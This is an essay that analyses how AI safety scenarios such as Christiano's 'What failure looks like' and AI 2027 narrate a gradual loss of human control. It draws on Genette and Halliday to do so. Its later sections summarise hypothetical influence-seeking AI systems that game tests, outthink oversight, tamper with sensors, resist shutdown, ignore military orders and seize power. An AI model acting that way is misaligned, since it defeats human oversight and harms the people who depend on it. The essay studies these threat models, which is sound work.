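# How AI safety scenarios narrate a gradual loss of control that nobody causes

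## The four texts and how to read a loss that nobody causes

Some writers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could do grave harm and how to prevent it, describe a future in which people gradually lose control. Loss of control here means that people can no longer steer their economy, state or technology, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. In these accounts, it results from many ordinary decisions, without anyone planning it and without a single disaster to mark it. For example, a firm lets software run one department, a competitor does the same to keep up, and a ministry starts to rely on automated advice because the advice is good.

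Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote one of the best-known versions, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. It opens with what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its makers by surprise and "quickly achieves a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity". He thought failure would probably look different. He expected institutions to get steadily better at pursuing whatever they can measure, while human intentions count for less and less. He also expected that some AI systems would tend to enlarge their own influence, and that these might one day stop cooperating. But he wrote that his expectations would move back towards the stereotype if AI progress were fast enough.

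The image he set aside is a takeover plot, a story in which an AI or a group of AIs deliberately seizes power from people. The outcome in the first half of his post is agentless, meaning that no person, organisation or AI system intends it or causes it alone.

### The texts

Christiano's post appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the AI safety debate. It is roughly 2,500 words long and mostly in the future tense. The only people it names are Bob and Alice, who illustrate a point about voting, and it gives no dates for its events. He wrote for people who already knew the debate, so he mentions "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want, without explaining it. He said that none of his concerns were new, and he aimed to describe them more realistically.

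Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, followed in 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful actors, none of them dominant. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is Critch's term for a process that reaches the same result whichever actors carry out its steps. He says at the start that he is writing for researchers and institutions who think about existential risk from AI, and above all for AI researchers. The post alternates short stories with argument. Its first story, the Production Web, is about 600 words long and begins with a new kind of management software and ends with human extinction. Critch then retells it with some of the roles exchanged.

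Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (January 2025) address a related worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, an academic paper for researchers and policymakers. They discuss the economy, culture and the state in turn. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system does what people want, and apply the word to institutions as well as AI systems. They argue that institutions have served people reasonably well because institutions have needed people to work, pay taxes and obey. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

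*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) takes a very different form. It went online on 3 April 2025 as a website with dated entries in the present tense, figures for computing power and revenue, an invented company called OpenBrain, and two endings. It is much the longest of the four texts and addresses the widest public. It was meant to start a broad conversation, with prizes promised for the best rival scenarios. The contributions page credits the content to Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. Critch credits Alexander with an earlier contribution to the subject, the 2016 phrase "ascended economy", which describes a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values.

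*AI 2027* also differs from the rest in purpose. Christiano, Critch and Kulveit's group each set out to describe something other than the usual takeover. *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy and says it was not trying to reach any particular ending. It was written period by period until it reached an ending, then that draft was thrown away and the process repeated.

### What a plot needs

A plot usually needs someone who acts, an event and a turning point. Three of the four texts mention in passing how hard these are to supply.

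Critch wants readers to look for the feedback that keeps a process going, such as competitive pressure, and warns that they won't find it in "the default 'cast' of agents we use to compose our narratives". An agentless story can still have plenty of people in it, and the Production Web has managers, board members, regulators and bankers. Critch gives two explanations of how it ends, neither of which has a protagonist. In one, many agents each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible; in the other, competition to produce more gradually shut humans out. He regards the two as compatible, just as chemistry and biology are compatible accounts of a body.

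A gradual loss of control is hard to narrate because its events are the wrong scale. One company handing its scheduling to software is too small an event to matter, and the combined change across all such companies is too large for anyone to watch. Kulveit and colleagues add that the thing at risk is hard to see. Institutions depend on human work and cooperation, and people overlook how much this dependence protects them "because we have never seen its absence". A story about losing that protection therefore has to make readers miss something they had not noticed.

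Christiano doubts that there will be "any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Such a moment of recognition would be different from the point of no return, after which people could not regain control even if they tried. In the Production Web, people eventually become certain of what has happened, but by then they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The point of no return comes somewhere earlier in the story, and nobody in the story identifies it, so a narrator who wanted to build a scene around it would have to know more than the characters do.

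Writers on environmental harm had already faced much of this problem. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon used "slow violence" to mean harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as the spread of toxic waste, and that people often don't count as violence at all. He argued that news and politics reward spectacle, so writers have to find striking images for harm that isn't spectacular. In *The Great Derangement* (2016), the novelist Amitav Ghosh asked why serious fiction had done so little with climate change. Part of his answer was that some events are too sudden, rather than too slow. If a freak storm hit in a realist novel, readers would find it so improbable that they would think the author was cheating. Ghosh also argued that the modern novel had narrowed to the moral lives of individuals and no longer tended to follow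 people as a group, a complaint that applies directly to AI. Nixon's cases apply less well because the writers he studied, such as Ken Saro-Wiwa on oil in the Niger Delta, could often name a company responsible, and there is no such company when nobody causes the loss of control.

### Pace and repetition

In *Narrative Discourse*, first published in 1972, the French literary theorist Gérard Genette compared the time that events take with the amount of text a narrator spends on them. The ratio can take any value, but he found that novelists have mostly kept to four forms. In a descriptive pause, the text continues while no time passes in the story. In a scene, usually a dialogue, the text and the events are treated by convention as taking the same time. In a summary, a few paragraphs or pages cover days, months or years "without details of action or speech". In an ellipsis, the narrator skips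 the time altogether. Until the end of the nineteenth century, novels got their rhythm from alternating scene and summary. Decisive events happened in scenes, and summary covered the time between them.

A gradual loss fits that rhythm badly, since it takes place almost entirely in the waiting room.

Scenario writers have a further reason to prefer summary that novelists don't share. Every added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true as a whole. If a story contains five details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has about a one in three chance of being right (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Christiano wrote near the end of his post that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, and he kept his own imprecise. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland also grants that vague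 claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it valuable to work out specific hypotheses in detail even when any one of them is improbable. The choice between scene and summary is therefore partly a disagreement about what a scenario is for. Dates and dialogue are a liability if the purpose is to state a mechanism that could operate in many different futures, but they are useful if the purpose is to expose assumptions to correction, because a summary gives critics very little to correct.

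Genette's other useful distinction concerns how often a narrator tells an event. Narrators usually tell once what happened once. In iterative telling, the narrator tells once what happened many times, as in "every day of the week I went to bed early". Older novelists used this as background. In *Eugénie Grandet*, Balzac describes the Grandet household's daily routine to prepare for one evening in November 1819, when the servant lights the fire for the first time. Proust showed that iterative telling can be much more than background. By Genette's rough count, the "Combray" part of his novel has 86 iterative pages and 52 that tell single occasions.

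Iterative telling leaves out the small changes that make up a gradual loss, even though it seems the natural way to narrate firms that keep automating and regulators that keep falling behind. Genette points out that repetition is a mental construction, which removes whatever is peculiar to each occurrence and keeps only what it shares with the others. The tenth decision handed to a machine leaves people with slightly less influence than the ninth did, and a sentence that covers all ten at once cannot show this. The writer has to indicate the change with an adverb, usually "increasingly" or "eventually", which tells readers that something has changed without showing them the change.

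### Who does what to whom

Genette's terms describe time but not responsibility. Responsibility can be studied through transitivity, which the linguist M. A. K. Halliday uses to mean the analysis of clauses by who acts, by what kind of process, and on whom, rather than just whether a verb takes an object. In 1971 Halliday applied it to William Golding's novel *The Inheritors* (1955), in which a small band of Neanderthals meets a group of modern humans and is destroyed. Golding tells most of the book from the point of view of Lok, one of the Neanderthals, and switches to that of the modern humans near the end.

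Lok does not understand what is happening to his people, and Halliday located much of that incomprehension in the syntax. He counted the subjects of the clauses in a passage from Lok's part. Half of them were not people but parts of the body (8) or inanimate objects (20). Half of the human subjects (14) stood in clauses that described no action. Verbs that normally take an object often lacked one. In this language, Halliday wrote, "people act, but they do not act on things" (quoted in Clark 2008, *Salient Inferences*). They move only themselves. Halliday even claimed that the syntax contains no cause and effect. In the newcomers' part, human subjects act on objects far more often, and the vocabulary includes words for boats and sails.

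In one incident, a man across the river draws a bow and shoots at Lok. To Lok, a stick grows shorter at both ends and then springs back to full length, after which the dead tree beside his ear makes a noise and has a new twig on it. Although the man is in plain view, Golding leaves out that he caused any of this, and the reader infers it.

Halliday's essay became a classic of stylistics, the linguistic study of literary texts, but it also drew criticism. Stanley Fish objected in 1973 that nothing ties a grammatical pattern to one interpretation rather than another. David Hoover defended the method against Fish in 1999, but after checking Halliday's claims against a fuller corpus of the novel, he concluded that the main one was "simply wrong". The grammar of Lok's part is not uniformly intransitive, and some stretches are unusually transitive. For example, a Neanderthal woman can report clearly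 that the strangers killed someone and threw her into the water. Hoover agreed that passages like the one with the bow show the limits of Lok's understanding, but he thought the feeling of powerlessness comes from the plot, because Lok's people keep losing. In AI scenarios too, grammar can hide an actor in a given sentence, but a count of clauses does not by itself establish what readers feel about a whole text.

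Golding could also count on his readers to know what a bow is. They understand the attack when Lok doesn't, and the horror of the scene depends on that gap. Writers about the future lack this advantage. Nobody has yet seen an economy that runs without people, so the reader of a gradual AI scenario is closer to Lok's position than to Golding's.

A writer can remove the actor from a sentence in steps. "The guard locked the door" still names its actor, so the reader knows who did what and can wonder who gave the order and whether the guard might relent.

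In the passive, the sentence becomes "The door was locked." It no longer mentions the guard, but the verb still implies that somebody locked the door. A reader can still ask "By whom?", and the writer could add "to keep the prisoners in", because the implied person can have that purpose. But the reader no longer has a particular person to blame or plead with.

An intransitive verb, as in "The door locked", removes even the implied person. "By whom?" no longer fits, and "to keep the prisoners in" sounds odd. The door might have locked by itself, with a spring latch. It no longer occurs to the reader that somebody decided this or could have decided otherwise. The sentence still describes an event that happened at a particular moment.

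Turning the verb into a noun also removes the moment when the door locks. "The locking of the door" has no tense, so the reader cannot tell whether it has happened, is about to happen or happens every night. The noun can also become the subject of another verb. In "The locking of the door reduced movement in the building", a process replaces the guard as the subject.

When officials write like this, readers are right to be suspicious, because there was a guard. Readers can test an AI scenario by trying to put the actor back. Kulveit and colleagues write that human participation "gets displaced by more competitive machine alternatives", which mentions the machines that take over the work but not the people who install them. A sentence later they identify those people as "decision-makers at all levels", and say that those who resist will lose their places to others who do not. The actor is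 a crowd of people, any of whom could be replaced without changing the result. Leaving out the actor looked evasive in the case of the guard, but here it is close to accurate, though the reader still has no particular person to picture.

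## "What failure looks like", Part I: institutions that pursue what can be measured

Christiano starts Part I of *What failure looks like* with Bob, a voter, and Alice, a candidate. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behavior and search it for whatever would win his vote. These methods suit any goal that, like winning a vote, people can measure easily and soon. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder. The answer depends on whether she would help create the kind of society he wants, which may take decades to find out, and nobody can rerun the election to compare. Christiano concludes that trial and error can't settle this question, and that whoever helps Bob has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

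Bob might not notice whether someone is persuading him or helping him, because either way he has a conversation about Alice and comes away with an opinion.

Christiano restates the contrast as five pairs of goals. It is easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, easier to make them feel certain than to increase their knowledge, and easier to raise the life satisfaction they report than to help them live well. Police can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and investors can increase their wealth on paper more easily than their control over resources. The easier goal in each pair is a measurable proxy for what people care about. Christiano writes four of the five pairs in the first person ("my wealth on paper"), so readers first see the problem as something that could happen to them before he applies it to institutions.

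Machine learning produces systems by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping the ones that score well. Christiano therefore expects it to widen the gap between goals that people can measure and goals that they can't. His argument requires only that the score differ a little from what people want and that the search be thorough enough to exploit the difference, so no system has to want anything harmful. The idea resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A reviewer who posts as niplav thought Christiano should have linked to the law or explained how his point differed. One difference is that Christiano also describes a contest over who directs society. He considers people thinking and talking about the future they want to be a powerful force today, and he expects that force to lose influence to reasoning that comes out of trial and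 error.

### The word "eventually"

Christiano then covers four institutions in two sentences each. The first sentence describes a familiar function, and the second begins with "Eventually".

| Institution | At first | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit | Manipulate consumers, capture regulators, extort and steal |
| Investors | Own shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes use the profits to affect the world | Listen to advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect |
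| Law enforcement | Reduces complaints and makes people report feeling safer | Creates a false sense of security, hides its failures, suppresses complaints and coerces citizens |
| Legislation | Seems to address real problems and help constituents | Undermines people's ability to perceive problems and offers convincing stories about where the world is going |

In three of the four cases, a pronoun after "Eventually" refers to the original function. Corporations deliver value to consumers, and eventually "this mostly means" manipulation and theft. The function keeps its name and the measure keeps improving, while the activity becomes nearly the opposite of what the name describes.

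The loss is therefore largely a change in what ordinary words refer to. Suppose city officials announce that security has improved. At first, this means that there are fewer robberies. Years later, the same announcement means that more people say in surveys that they feel secure, partly because they no longer hear about the robberies.

Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, calls most proxies impossible translations, because the goal is abstract and has several meanings while the measure is supposed to have only one. "Security" can mean a low risk of robbery, freedom from fear or a police force that comes when people call. A survey question covers one of these, and an institution that tries to improve its survey results can neglect the rest without anyone redefining the word. On this view, Christiano's claim that the proxies will "come apart" from what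 people care about is slightly misleading, because they never matched it.

The examples also don't all fit the pattern. The one about legislation has no honest phase, because its first sentence is only about seeming to address real problems. In the one about investors, Christiano puts "own" in quotation marks from the start, as if the word had already begun to lose its meaning.

The two sentences leave out everything between them that could make a plot. Genette calls this an ellipsis, and "eventually" marks where a novelist would put the middle of the story. Donald Hobson filled in part of this middle in a comment under *What failure looks like*. He imagined a system that is told to reduce crime and makes the crime report form longer, so that reported crime falls. A victim giving up partway through a long form is much easier to picture than "creating a false sense of security". But Hobson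 meant his example as an objection. He thought people would quickly see what the system was doing and correct it, and that this would have to happen many times before the system found a trick that nobody noticed. He expected the remaining mismatch to be no worse than that of modern capitalism.

Hobson's form shows a difficulty that Christiano's summary avoids. If readers can picture an abuse, the characters can probably notice it too.

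In one real case, people noticed that a measure was being abused, but the abuse continued for some time. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and whose figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Cities at first became much safer, but the system also led to widespread underreporting and misreporting of crime. In one year, according to Clarke, New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was only about 40 per cent. People inside the police therefore knew both that crime had fallen and that the official figure was badly wrong. Christiano's scenario requires that nobody in the police could still report such a discrepancy.

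### Crowds, forces and good news

After the four institutions, Christiano writes mostly about groups and forces. He mentions the broader population, intellectual elites, some states, human reasoning and the forces that are "gradually wresting control from humans", none of which could take part in a conversation. The most active subject is "we", who construct the proxies, repair them for a while, and by the end have lost any real ability to influence where society is going. "Wresting" is an odd verb here because it normally implies somebody pulling, and it belongs to the takeover plot that Christiano has set aside. He immediately plays it down by comparing these forces to corporate lobbying.

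Christiano comes closest to showing a character's mind when he describes the moods of groups. Much of the population vaguely senses that something has gone wrong, and there may be populist demands for reform, though he expects them to be badly aimed. Elites are unsure whether the state of the world is good or bad. He covers resistance in a single sentence, in which some states slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

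Christiano's most original device is to include good news where a reader expecting a catastrophe would look for ruin. He writes that people "really will be getting richer for a while", and adds that appearing prosperous is itself one of the measured goals. A country that opts out then looks worse by the standard most people use to judge countries, and a rising economy no longer shows that things are going well. Clarke points out that people who think all is well can cite the figures, because the AI systems are improving exactly those figures, while people who disagree may have only a feeling to offer that the world is not as good as it could be.

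The story is effective because it treats the signs readers would use to recognise a good outcome as symptoms of failure. This also makes it hard to check, because almost any encouraging number fits Christiano's account. A sceptic can reasonably ask how his world differs from one that is doing well. The answer has to be that people in his world could no longer change course if they wanted to. But he never shows them trying and failing in any particular case, so readers have to take the narrator's word for it.

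Readers also have to guess how bad the result is, because Part I is too abstract to picture and fits both extinction and an improvement on the present. Clarke, who found it "more confusing and nebulous" than Part II, listed four possible endings. In the worst, people slowly go extinct, much as insects do now. In another, they live without real freedom in addictive virtual worlds. The other two are better than the present, and the only loss is that people don't use most of the universe's resources. Clarke thought Christiano probably had one of these better endings in mind, in which human values survive as one influence among many, but couldn't see why it was the most likely.

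Christiano doubts that there will be any discrete point at which people recognise what has happened, which leaves nothing to organise these events into a plot. He still describes the world as going "off the rails", although a derailment is sudden and the passengers notice it at once. Six sentences in Part I begin with "Eventually", but none marks a turning point, because each reports a change that is already complete. The closing sentence jumps to a time when people have spread through the stars. Christiano later said that this jump did the most to make Part I misleading, because the whole period might be brief.

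### Why nobody stops it

Christiano tries to explain years of collective inaction without the usual assumption that people are stupid or corrupt. In his story, people at first notice that a proxy has gone wrong, improve it and restrict the worst abuses. In the police example, they might stop counting complaints and survey victims of crime instead.

As the system becomes more complex, however, people can no longer work out the right correction by thinking about it. They have to find corrections by trial and error too, keeping whichever scores best, and that score is another proxy. Suppose the city asks an AI system to design better oversight of the police and judges the designs by how much the public trusts them. The AI can raise trust by making the oversight work or by making it look impressive, so the city has the same problem one level up, and another layer of oversight would need its own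 score.

Two objections in the comments apply to this step. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, somewhat expected people to solve the problem by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. If he is right, they would not have to rely on trial and error to make the repairs. Jan Kulveit, later the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that human values might turn out to be a combination of easily measured goals and complex models of the world. Good enough proxies could then represent what people care about, though he wasn't sure of this. Shah's objection is more damaging because Christiano's story requires AI to be much better at winning Bob's vote than at helping Bob think. If that changes, the repairs need not fail.

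In the final stage, Christiano writes, large attempts at repair meet resistance from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". This resistance is hard to picture, and the phrase covers both of the examples Clarke offers. In the first, a limited police system that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't file any. This system has no plan for humanity, and its resistance amounts to a small bribe. In the second, a more general system might divide people's attention among different issues, cut funding for research into better AI and undermine the leaders of the opposition, which is close to a takeover plot.

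Clarke thought Christiano had not made clear why people wouldn't reverse course in time, and added reasons that are easier to imagine. Companies lobby against limits on the systems they profit from, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. Once AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools close, and giving up AI becomes as hard as giving up electricity would be.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Individual Māori tribes gained by selling land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Together, the tribes lost much of their influence over the country's future. In 1848 alone, the British bought more than 30 per cent of New Zealand for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Shah called the example a surprisingly good fit, and the trading phase shows how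 people can lose control through a series of sensible bargains. But the British caused part of the loss deliberately. They wanted the land, and once established, they took more of it by manipulation, confiscation and war.

### Whether it has already happened

Some readers thought Part I described the present. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked in the comments whether it was a future catastrophe or "just a description of current events". He thought that existing machine learning had already made these problems much worse, and that civilisation had little ability left to get anything it couldn't measure quickly. He asked what one should do next if all this had already happened. The only reply was that he could always get a job at a company that controls an important algorithm. Years later, another commenter quoted the two sentences about corporations and called them the most succinct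 summary of the problems with corporatism he had seen.

Tobias Baumann drew a different conclusion from the same resemblance. He agreed that the stereotyped catastrophe was unlikely, but pointed out that people and organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and he questioned why powerful AI should make this worse. Difficulty with hard-to-measure goals seemed to him a limitation of current machine learning, and he thought a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue such goals too. He saw these as perennial problems that might get better or worse. He admitted that this didn't make "a very appealing tale of doom" and suggested that it might be best to do without such tales.

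Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to a few technologies that try many things and do more of what works, or that choose whatever they predict will work. Such technologies favour goals with a clear score. He agreed that advanced AI need not have this bias, and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. He also thought that overcoming the bias would, in some real sense, require solving alignment. This answers Baumann's question about why the problem might get worse, at least for the kind of AI Christiano expected. It doesn't establish how much worse, and the story depends on that, because a society that pursues proxies somewhat harder than ours could presumably cope as ours does.

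Because Part I resembles the present, readers can supply the details that Christiano leaves out. Most of them know of a company or a police force that has done some of these things. The resemblance also explains why nobody in the story raises the alarm, since the loss looks like ordinary lobbying and bad management. Shah, reviewing the post a year later, agreed that it was light on concrete details but still found its abstract stories more compelling than most descriptions of the future.

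But Part I's resemblance to the present weakens it as a story of loss. Readers who recognise everything in it have no earlier, better state to compare it with, and they already know that people can live with these problems. Christiano's future differs from the present mainly in how far the problems have gone, and the word "eventually" doesn't specify how far that is. The least familiar part is that attempts to fix these problems fail at every level, which would turn a familiar nuisance into a permanent loss of control. Christiano gives that part one paragraph, without an institution or an example.

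## "What failure looks like", Part II: how an adversary enters the story

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano gives a stronger reason why attempts at repair would fail. Some of the AI systems that people come to rely on may tend to preserve and expand their own power, which he calls influence-seeking, and those systems would benefit from resisting correction. He says this tendency can arise without anyone intending it, but by the end of Part II people face AI systems that work against them.

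### From pattern to opponent

Christiano's first examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He calls them all "patterns" and reasons that a pattern that increases its own influence can come to dominate a large system unless something competes with it or suppresses it. A pattern can do this without planning to, as when bindweed takes over a garden.

His wording is less neutral than his argument. He writes that the patterns "want to seek and expand their own influence", which is literally true of the bureaucrat but only a figure of speech for the bindweed. The nouns and verbs then change with each stage.

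| Stage | What Christiano calls them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with nature and society | Patterns | Want to expand their influence, tend to increase it |
| Training | Policies | Score well |
| Attempts to remove them | Influence-seekers | Game a standard, outthink their suppressors, avoid detection |
| Everyday use | Influence-seeking systems | Make themselves useful, look innocuous |
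| Point of no return | Influence-seeking systems | Stop behaving as intended, because their incentives have changed |
| Catastrophe | Automated systems | Go off the rails, start failing |

Christiano needs verbs such as "game" and "outthink" because selection works differently in training than in a garden. Bindweed survives by spreading, but a policy (Christiano's term for a way of behaving that developers try out in training) survives by doing well at its task, such as giving accurate medical advice. A tendency to spread helps it do that only if the system can work out that good advice will lead people to rely on it more. It then gives good advice to gain influence, and its score looks the same as that of a system that aims to help patients.

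Four years after the post appeared, a reader named Erich Grunewald said that this argument sounded circular, because training rewards effects on the objective and not effects on influence. Christiano replied with the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It reasons that it must make few errors in training to get them, so it does, and the training process keeps it. Training still takes no account of influence in this example, but it has selected a system that plans and can therefore game a test.

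Another commenter, John Maxwell, pointed to an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game but kept collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race as its designers intended. If doing what the designers want is the best route to influence, Maxwell asked, why didn't the system finish the race to fool them? He considered the answer that it was unaware of its supervisors, but doubted that awareness would change much. Christiano replied that he was mostly not worried about a system that receives a goal and then discovers that influence would help achieve it. He expected influence-seeking to emerge from random variation through selection during training.

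Christiano didn't know how often systems would come to seek influence. Many different goals would lead a system to do so, while the goal its designers intended is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seeking could be common. But developers modify successful systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano still found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. Kulveit suggested in the comments that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behaviour, in which case developers could partly suppress it by rewarding systems for using less computation.

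Up to this point, influence-seeking is a matter of degree, and a small change in training can produce slightly more of it. Christiano first uses the noun "influence-seeker" when he turns to removing influence-seeking, and from there systems either are influence-seekers or are not. If a ministry gives more work to whichever systems seem honest in its tests, an influence-seeker has a reason to seem honest, and a careless test can make things worse by promoting the systems that are best at passing it.

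Christiano calls attempts at suppression "immune systems". A virus can evade or damage an immune system but can't "outthink" one, whereas an immune system in his sense works only while the people or machines running it understand more than the influence-seekers do. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, developers have to automate the suppression. If they build it with machine learning, it is subject to the same pressure towards influence-seeking. Baumann, who had called the problems of Part I perennial, said much the same of Part II, since companies already seek influence and people can usually keep them in check to some degree. Christiano would have to answer that regulators can usually understand what a company is doing.

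Christiano also allows for an adversary that isn't a single AI. The reasoning could take place in one computer or be spread across "a whole economy of interacting agents", and engineers could produce it by repeatedly adjusting an automated company. Such a company might seek influence even though no person or program inside it does. Christiano doesn't develop this unusual antagonist. His next examples are individual wrongdoers: an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that is caught behaving badly, starts seizing resources and defends itself against being shut down. He adds that these cases aren't clearly separate from those in Part I where a proxy breaks down, so an investigator might not be able to tell whether a system was following a bad measure or seeking influence.

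People in the story broadly understand the danger. But they have trouble estimating its size, and prevention may be expensive, so they may not act until they get a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

"Eventually" begins a sentence again, and this time it marks a turning point. People could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from holding power after a catastrophe than from continuing to "play nice". Nothing inside them needs to have changed, because their earlier helpfulness was already a way of getting influence. The reader has to reinterpret years of useful service and sensible advice.

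### The cascade and the ignored order

Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few automated systems encounter conditions unlike those they were trained on and start to fail. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which fail in turn. For example, if a cyberattack closed a port, automated freight systems might send ships to the wrong places, and automated traders might react to shortages unlike any in their data. Frightened people also make mistakes, and the usual rewards and penalties no longer keep them at their jobs.

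At first the failure might look like any other breakdown of a complicated system, or like a conflict, since Christiano expects many people to sympathise with the AI systems. The difference is that powerful influence-seekers remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them.

The adversary almost disappears from Christiano's account of the cascade. He has just given the systems a motive, but here they "go off the rails" and "start failing", intransitive verbs that suit an accident. He doesn't specify which systems are confused and which have stopped cooperating. This uncertainty is realistic, since people living through the crisis probably couldn't tell either, but it leaves readers without a clear picture of the betrayal that the previous paragraph led them to expect.

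His other ending can happen without a visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, human control comes to depend on a complicated system with many parts. Leaders may one day find they have authority in name only. Military leaders might give an order "and find it is ignored", then panic and respond strongly. But the response may run into the same problem, and it may then be too late to regain control.

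This is the closest Christiano comes to a scene. "One day" introduces a single event, whereas Part I mostly covered whole periods with "eventually". People in a particular job do something and have a feeling about the result. But the reader doesn't learn the country, what the order was or who gave it, and nobody speaks. The three sentences contain "may" or "might" five times, so even this scene is only a possibility.

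The brief account of the ignored order shows people trying to take back control and failing, which Part I never does. It also shows that they recognise the loss only after it has happened. The leaders had lost control of the army before they gave the order, perhaps years before, but they had no way to find out as long as their orders matched what the systems would have done anyway. Readers can imagine that earlier period, when orders still seemed to work.

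The passive "is ignored" is also well chosen. "Ignored" implies that someone or something received the order and declined to carry it out, which a broken radio couldn't do, so the reader naturally asks who ignored it. It could be one AI, many systems acting separately, or officers who trust their software more than their commander. Christiano conveys much of the menace of a mutiny without having to depict the mutineers. The next paragraph begins by mentioning "similar bloodless revolutions", in which influence-seekers might gain power legally or by deception, and the word "revolutions" also suggests that someone carried them out.

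### Carl Shulman and the robot armies

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected in the comments under *What failure looks like* that this kind of phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize the world. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by that stage. AI systems that pursued bad proxies or sought influence would come to control or create that military power, and would take what people owned. Eventually people would be unable to fight back even if united.

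His evidence was a Vox article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, with a headline about an AI disaster that wouldn't look like the Terminator. Matthews wrote that Christiano's first scenario didn't quite involve human extinction and instead "envisions human irrelevance, as we become agents of machines we created". He also took "influence" to mean influence over people, the kind a founder needs with investors or a lobbyist needs with Congress. On this reading, the danger in Part II comes from extremely persuasive machines, which keep giving advice after society breaks down, and some people follow it.

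Christiano agreed that Matthews had misread "influence" and took some of the blame for choosing the word. He wrote that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, but it isn't what comes to mind when people hear "influence". He had preferred "influence" to "power" partly because "power" tends to start debates about what power is. He thought Matthews had described Part I more accurately, and that Part I also suited the article's theme better, "since Part II really is more like Terminator". He also corrected a passage in which Matthews described the danger as AI systems becoming worse at their assigned goals. Christiano wrote that the problem was instead that influence-seeking systems would eventually be in conflict with people and might be far more capable.

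But Christiano didn't want to put robot armies in the foreground. He thought people would probably fail before any army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. Readers who pictured such a war might conclude that unity and stability would solve the problem, when these would only buy time. Shulman accepted that AI could take over earlier and by other means, but argued that in every version it ends up controlling the means of coercion, and that saying so helps readers understand where the story ends. He suspected that Christiano's interest in how the world gets onto a bad path had left the ending unclear. Christiano conceded the point about the ending and called his own phrase "lots of obvious destruction" an understatement, but he stood by his example of an ignored order as basically accurate.

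Another AI safety researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, questioned whether Part II needed armies. She could imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion, with people killed only as an afterthought. Everyone might agree to "euthanasia", possibly without understanding what that meant. Any violence might be mostly between humans.

In the argument about Part I, Christiano thought developers could probably build AI systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. The videos would still look fine after society had gone badly wrong. People would have to understand facts too complicated for them in order to see the problem, and asking whether robots were killing anyone wouldn't help.

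He ended Part I before any violence for several reasons. He wanted to describe the last period in which people could have changed the outcome, and by the time robot armies are killing everyone, it is far too late. He also thought that a reasonable person who heard "robots kill everyone" would be incredulous and would look for the earlier point where things got out of control. And a story about killer robots makes the problem seem too easy, because readers suppose that giving AI a goal that rules out killing is enough.

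Shulman replied that Christiano had himself described how a system judged by videos could go wrong by taking control of the camera, which may be much easier than making the world good. He asked whether Christiano now thought no company would build such a system, or only meant that the AI would corrupt the cameras before the armies appeared. He pointed out that Matthews's readers would conclude that the armies never appear.

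Christiano said he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought the most typical failures were ones where people came close to succeeding and, for a while, at least prevented AI from tampering with sensors and killing people. Most routes to tampering would leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow "shortly later in objective time", perhaps after about a year.

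By "objective time" he meant calendar time. If AI greatly speeds up research and decision-making, an enormous amount can happen in one year. The story can therefore be gradual, in the sense of having many steps, without being slow. Part I reads like the history of several generations because it goes through so many institutional changes, but these might all fit between two elections.

Part I has no agent behind the loss of control partly because of where Christiano ends the story. If he had continued for another year, he would have had to narrate a takeover. Shulman doubted that the period before a takeover would last at all. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control. The one mixed outcome he could imagine was a patchwork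 of states, in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China, for example, while people still controlled Japan's robot army.

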